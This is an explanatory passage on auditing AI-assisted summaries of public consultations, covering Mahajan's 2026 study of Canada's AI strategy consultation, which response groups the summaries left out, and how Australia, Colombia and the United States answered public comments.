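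Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy received over 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials used several language models to process them, and people reviewed the work at several stages. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared the responses on two topics, education and public trust, with the six-sentence official summary of each. Software scored how close in meaning each person's response was to the nearest summary sentence. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

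| Group of similar responses | Topic | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of how schools adopt technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Skepticism toward AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
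| Workforce skills for a digital economy | Education | 335 | 0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0% |

The summaries excluded 16.9 percent of people on education and 15.3 percent on trust. Those totals mean little, because about 16 percent of any bell-shaped set of scores falls more than one standard deviation below the average, however good the summary is. The more important finding is that the two groups with the highest exclusion rates were both critical of how institutions handle technology, while almost everyone who wrote about workforce skills or building trust was close to some sentence in the summary.

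The pattern has exceptions. Skeptics of AI in education were rarely excluded, while half of those who wanted transparency were excluded, even though the summary on trust begins with transparency. Similarity scores are evidently a rough measure of whether a summary represents someone. Short responses also scored lower, perhaps because they gave the software little to match.

Mahajan also compared each summary with random sets of six responses. The official summaries scored 9.1 and 8.0 percent lower than the average random set. Part of that gap may be due to style, since members of the public write more like one another than like a government report. The comparison included no summary written entirely by people, so the results don't show that officials working alone would have done better.

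Five of the 20 ideas that Mahajan matched between the education responses and the summary were softer in tone in the summary. For example, the summary reported that people emphasized critical thinking over narrow technical training, but the people whose responses were closest to that sentence wanted critical thinking to replace training in AI.

Mahajan built a free tool that shows officials which groups of responses are far from every sentence in a draft, so they can revise it. The tool is useful, but an official could raise the similarity score by borrowing the critics' vocabulary without reporting their objection, so a person should read the responses with the lowest scores. The government could also publish the size of each group and one typical response in full, which would let readers check the summary.

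### A recorded place for what doesn't fit

Every consultation needs limits, and people will raise concerns outside them. Organizers can record each of these concerns, count how many people share it, and send it to the body with power over it. The environmental appendix to the Snohomish County report apparently lacked such a count. The Collective Intelligence Project could have counted support for not developing AI at all on a separate list, so that this option didn't compete with proposals OpenAI might adopt.

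Letting members raise concerns outside the agenda gives people a way to use one consultation to campaign about another subject. Organizers could limit this by setting aside 30 minutes for members to name other concerns and vote on them, then returning to the agenda.

Minority reports protect members who stay on topic but lose the vote. Any group above a set size, perhaps a tenth of the members, could explain its position in its own words, and the organizers would publish the statement with the number of people who signed it. A view held by 40 percent of members could still matter to a council, and a minority report would give the reasons for it as well as the level of support.

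A vivid dissent could get all the attention. Reporters may prefer covering six members' warning of catastrophe to covering 35 recommendations about audits and appeals. Printing the number of signatories at the top of the dissent wouldn't prevent this, but it would make the dissent harder to misrepresent.

### Answering the main concerns

People who write to a government usually want to know what happened to their argument. Aaronson and Moreno compared how three governments handled consultations on AI, including a US consultation on models whose weights anyone can download.

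| Country | Open for comments | Submissions | What the government published afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | 510 | An interim response in January 2024 that linked concerns to planned measures |
| Colombia | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | 73 | A final roadmap six days after comments closed, with no changes marked |
| United States | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | 326 | A report in July 2024 that didn't explain how comments had influenced it |

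The American request had 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The Colombian ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analyzed the comments and used relevant ones in the final document. The ministry didn't mark the changes, so outsiders can't tell what they were.

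Australia did much better. Its response addressed suggestions from particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, and the government set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Yet *Lost in Translation* concludes that none of the three governments was truly responsive, because none really changed its policies after hearing from the public. That standard seems too strict, since a government can take an objection seriously, explain why it disagrees and keep the policy unchanged.

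But published answers can become a formality. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. When an agency replies only that it "considered" a concern, the person who raised it doesn't learn how the agency weighed it.

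A useful reply would state the concern in terms its supporters would accept, then say which facts the government agrees with, what it decided, and what evidence might change that decision. Two sentences in the AI Action Plan could have told the thousands of people who wrote about copyright whether officials had rejected their argument or were leaving it to the courts.
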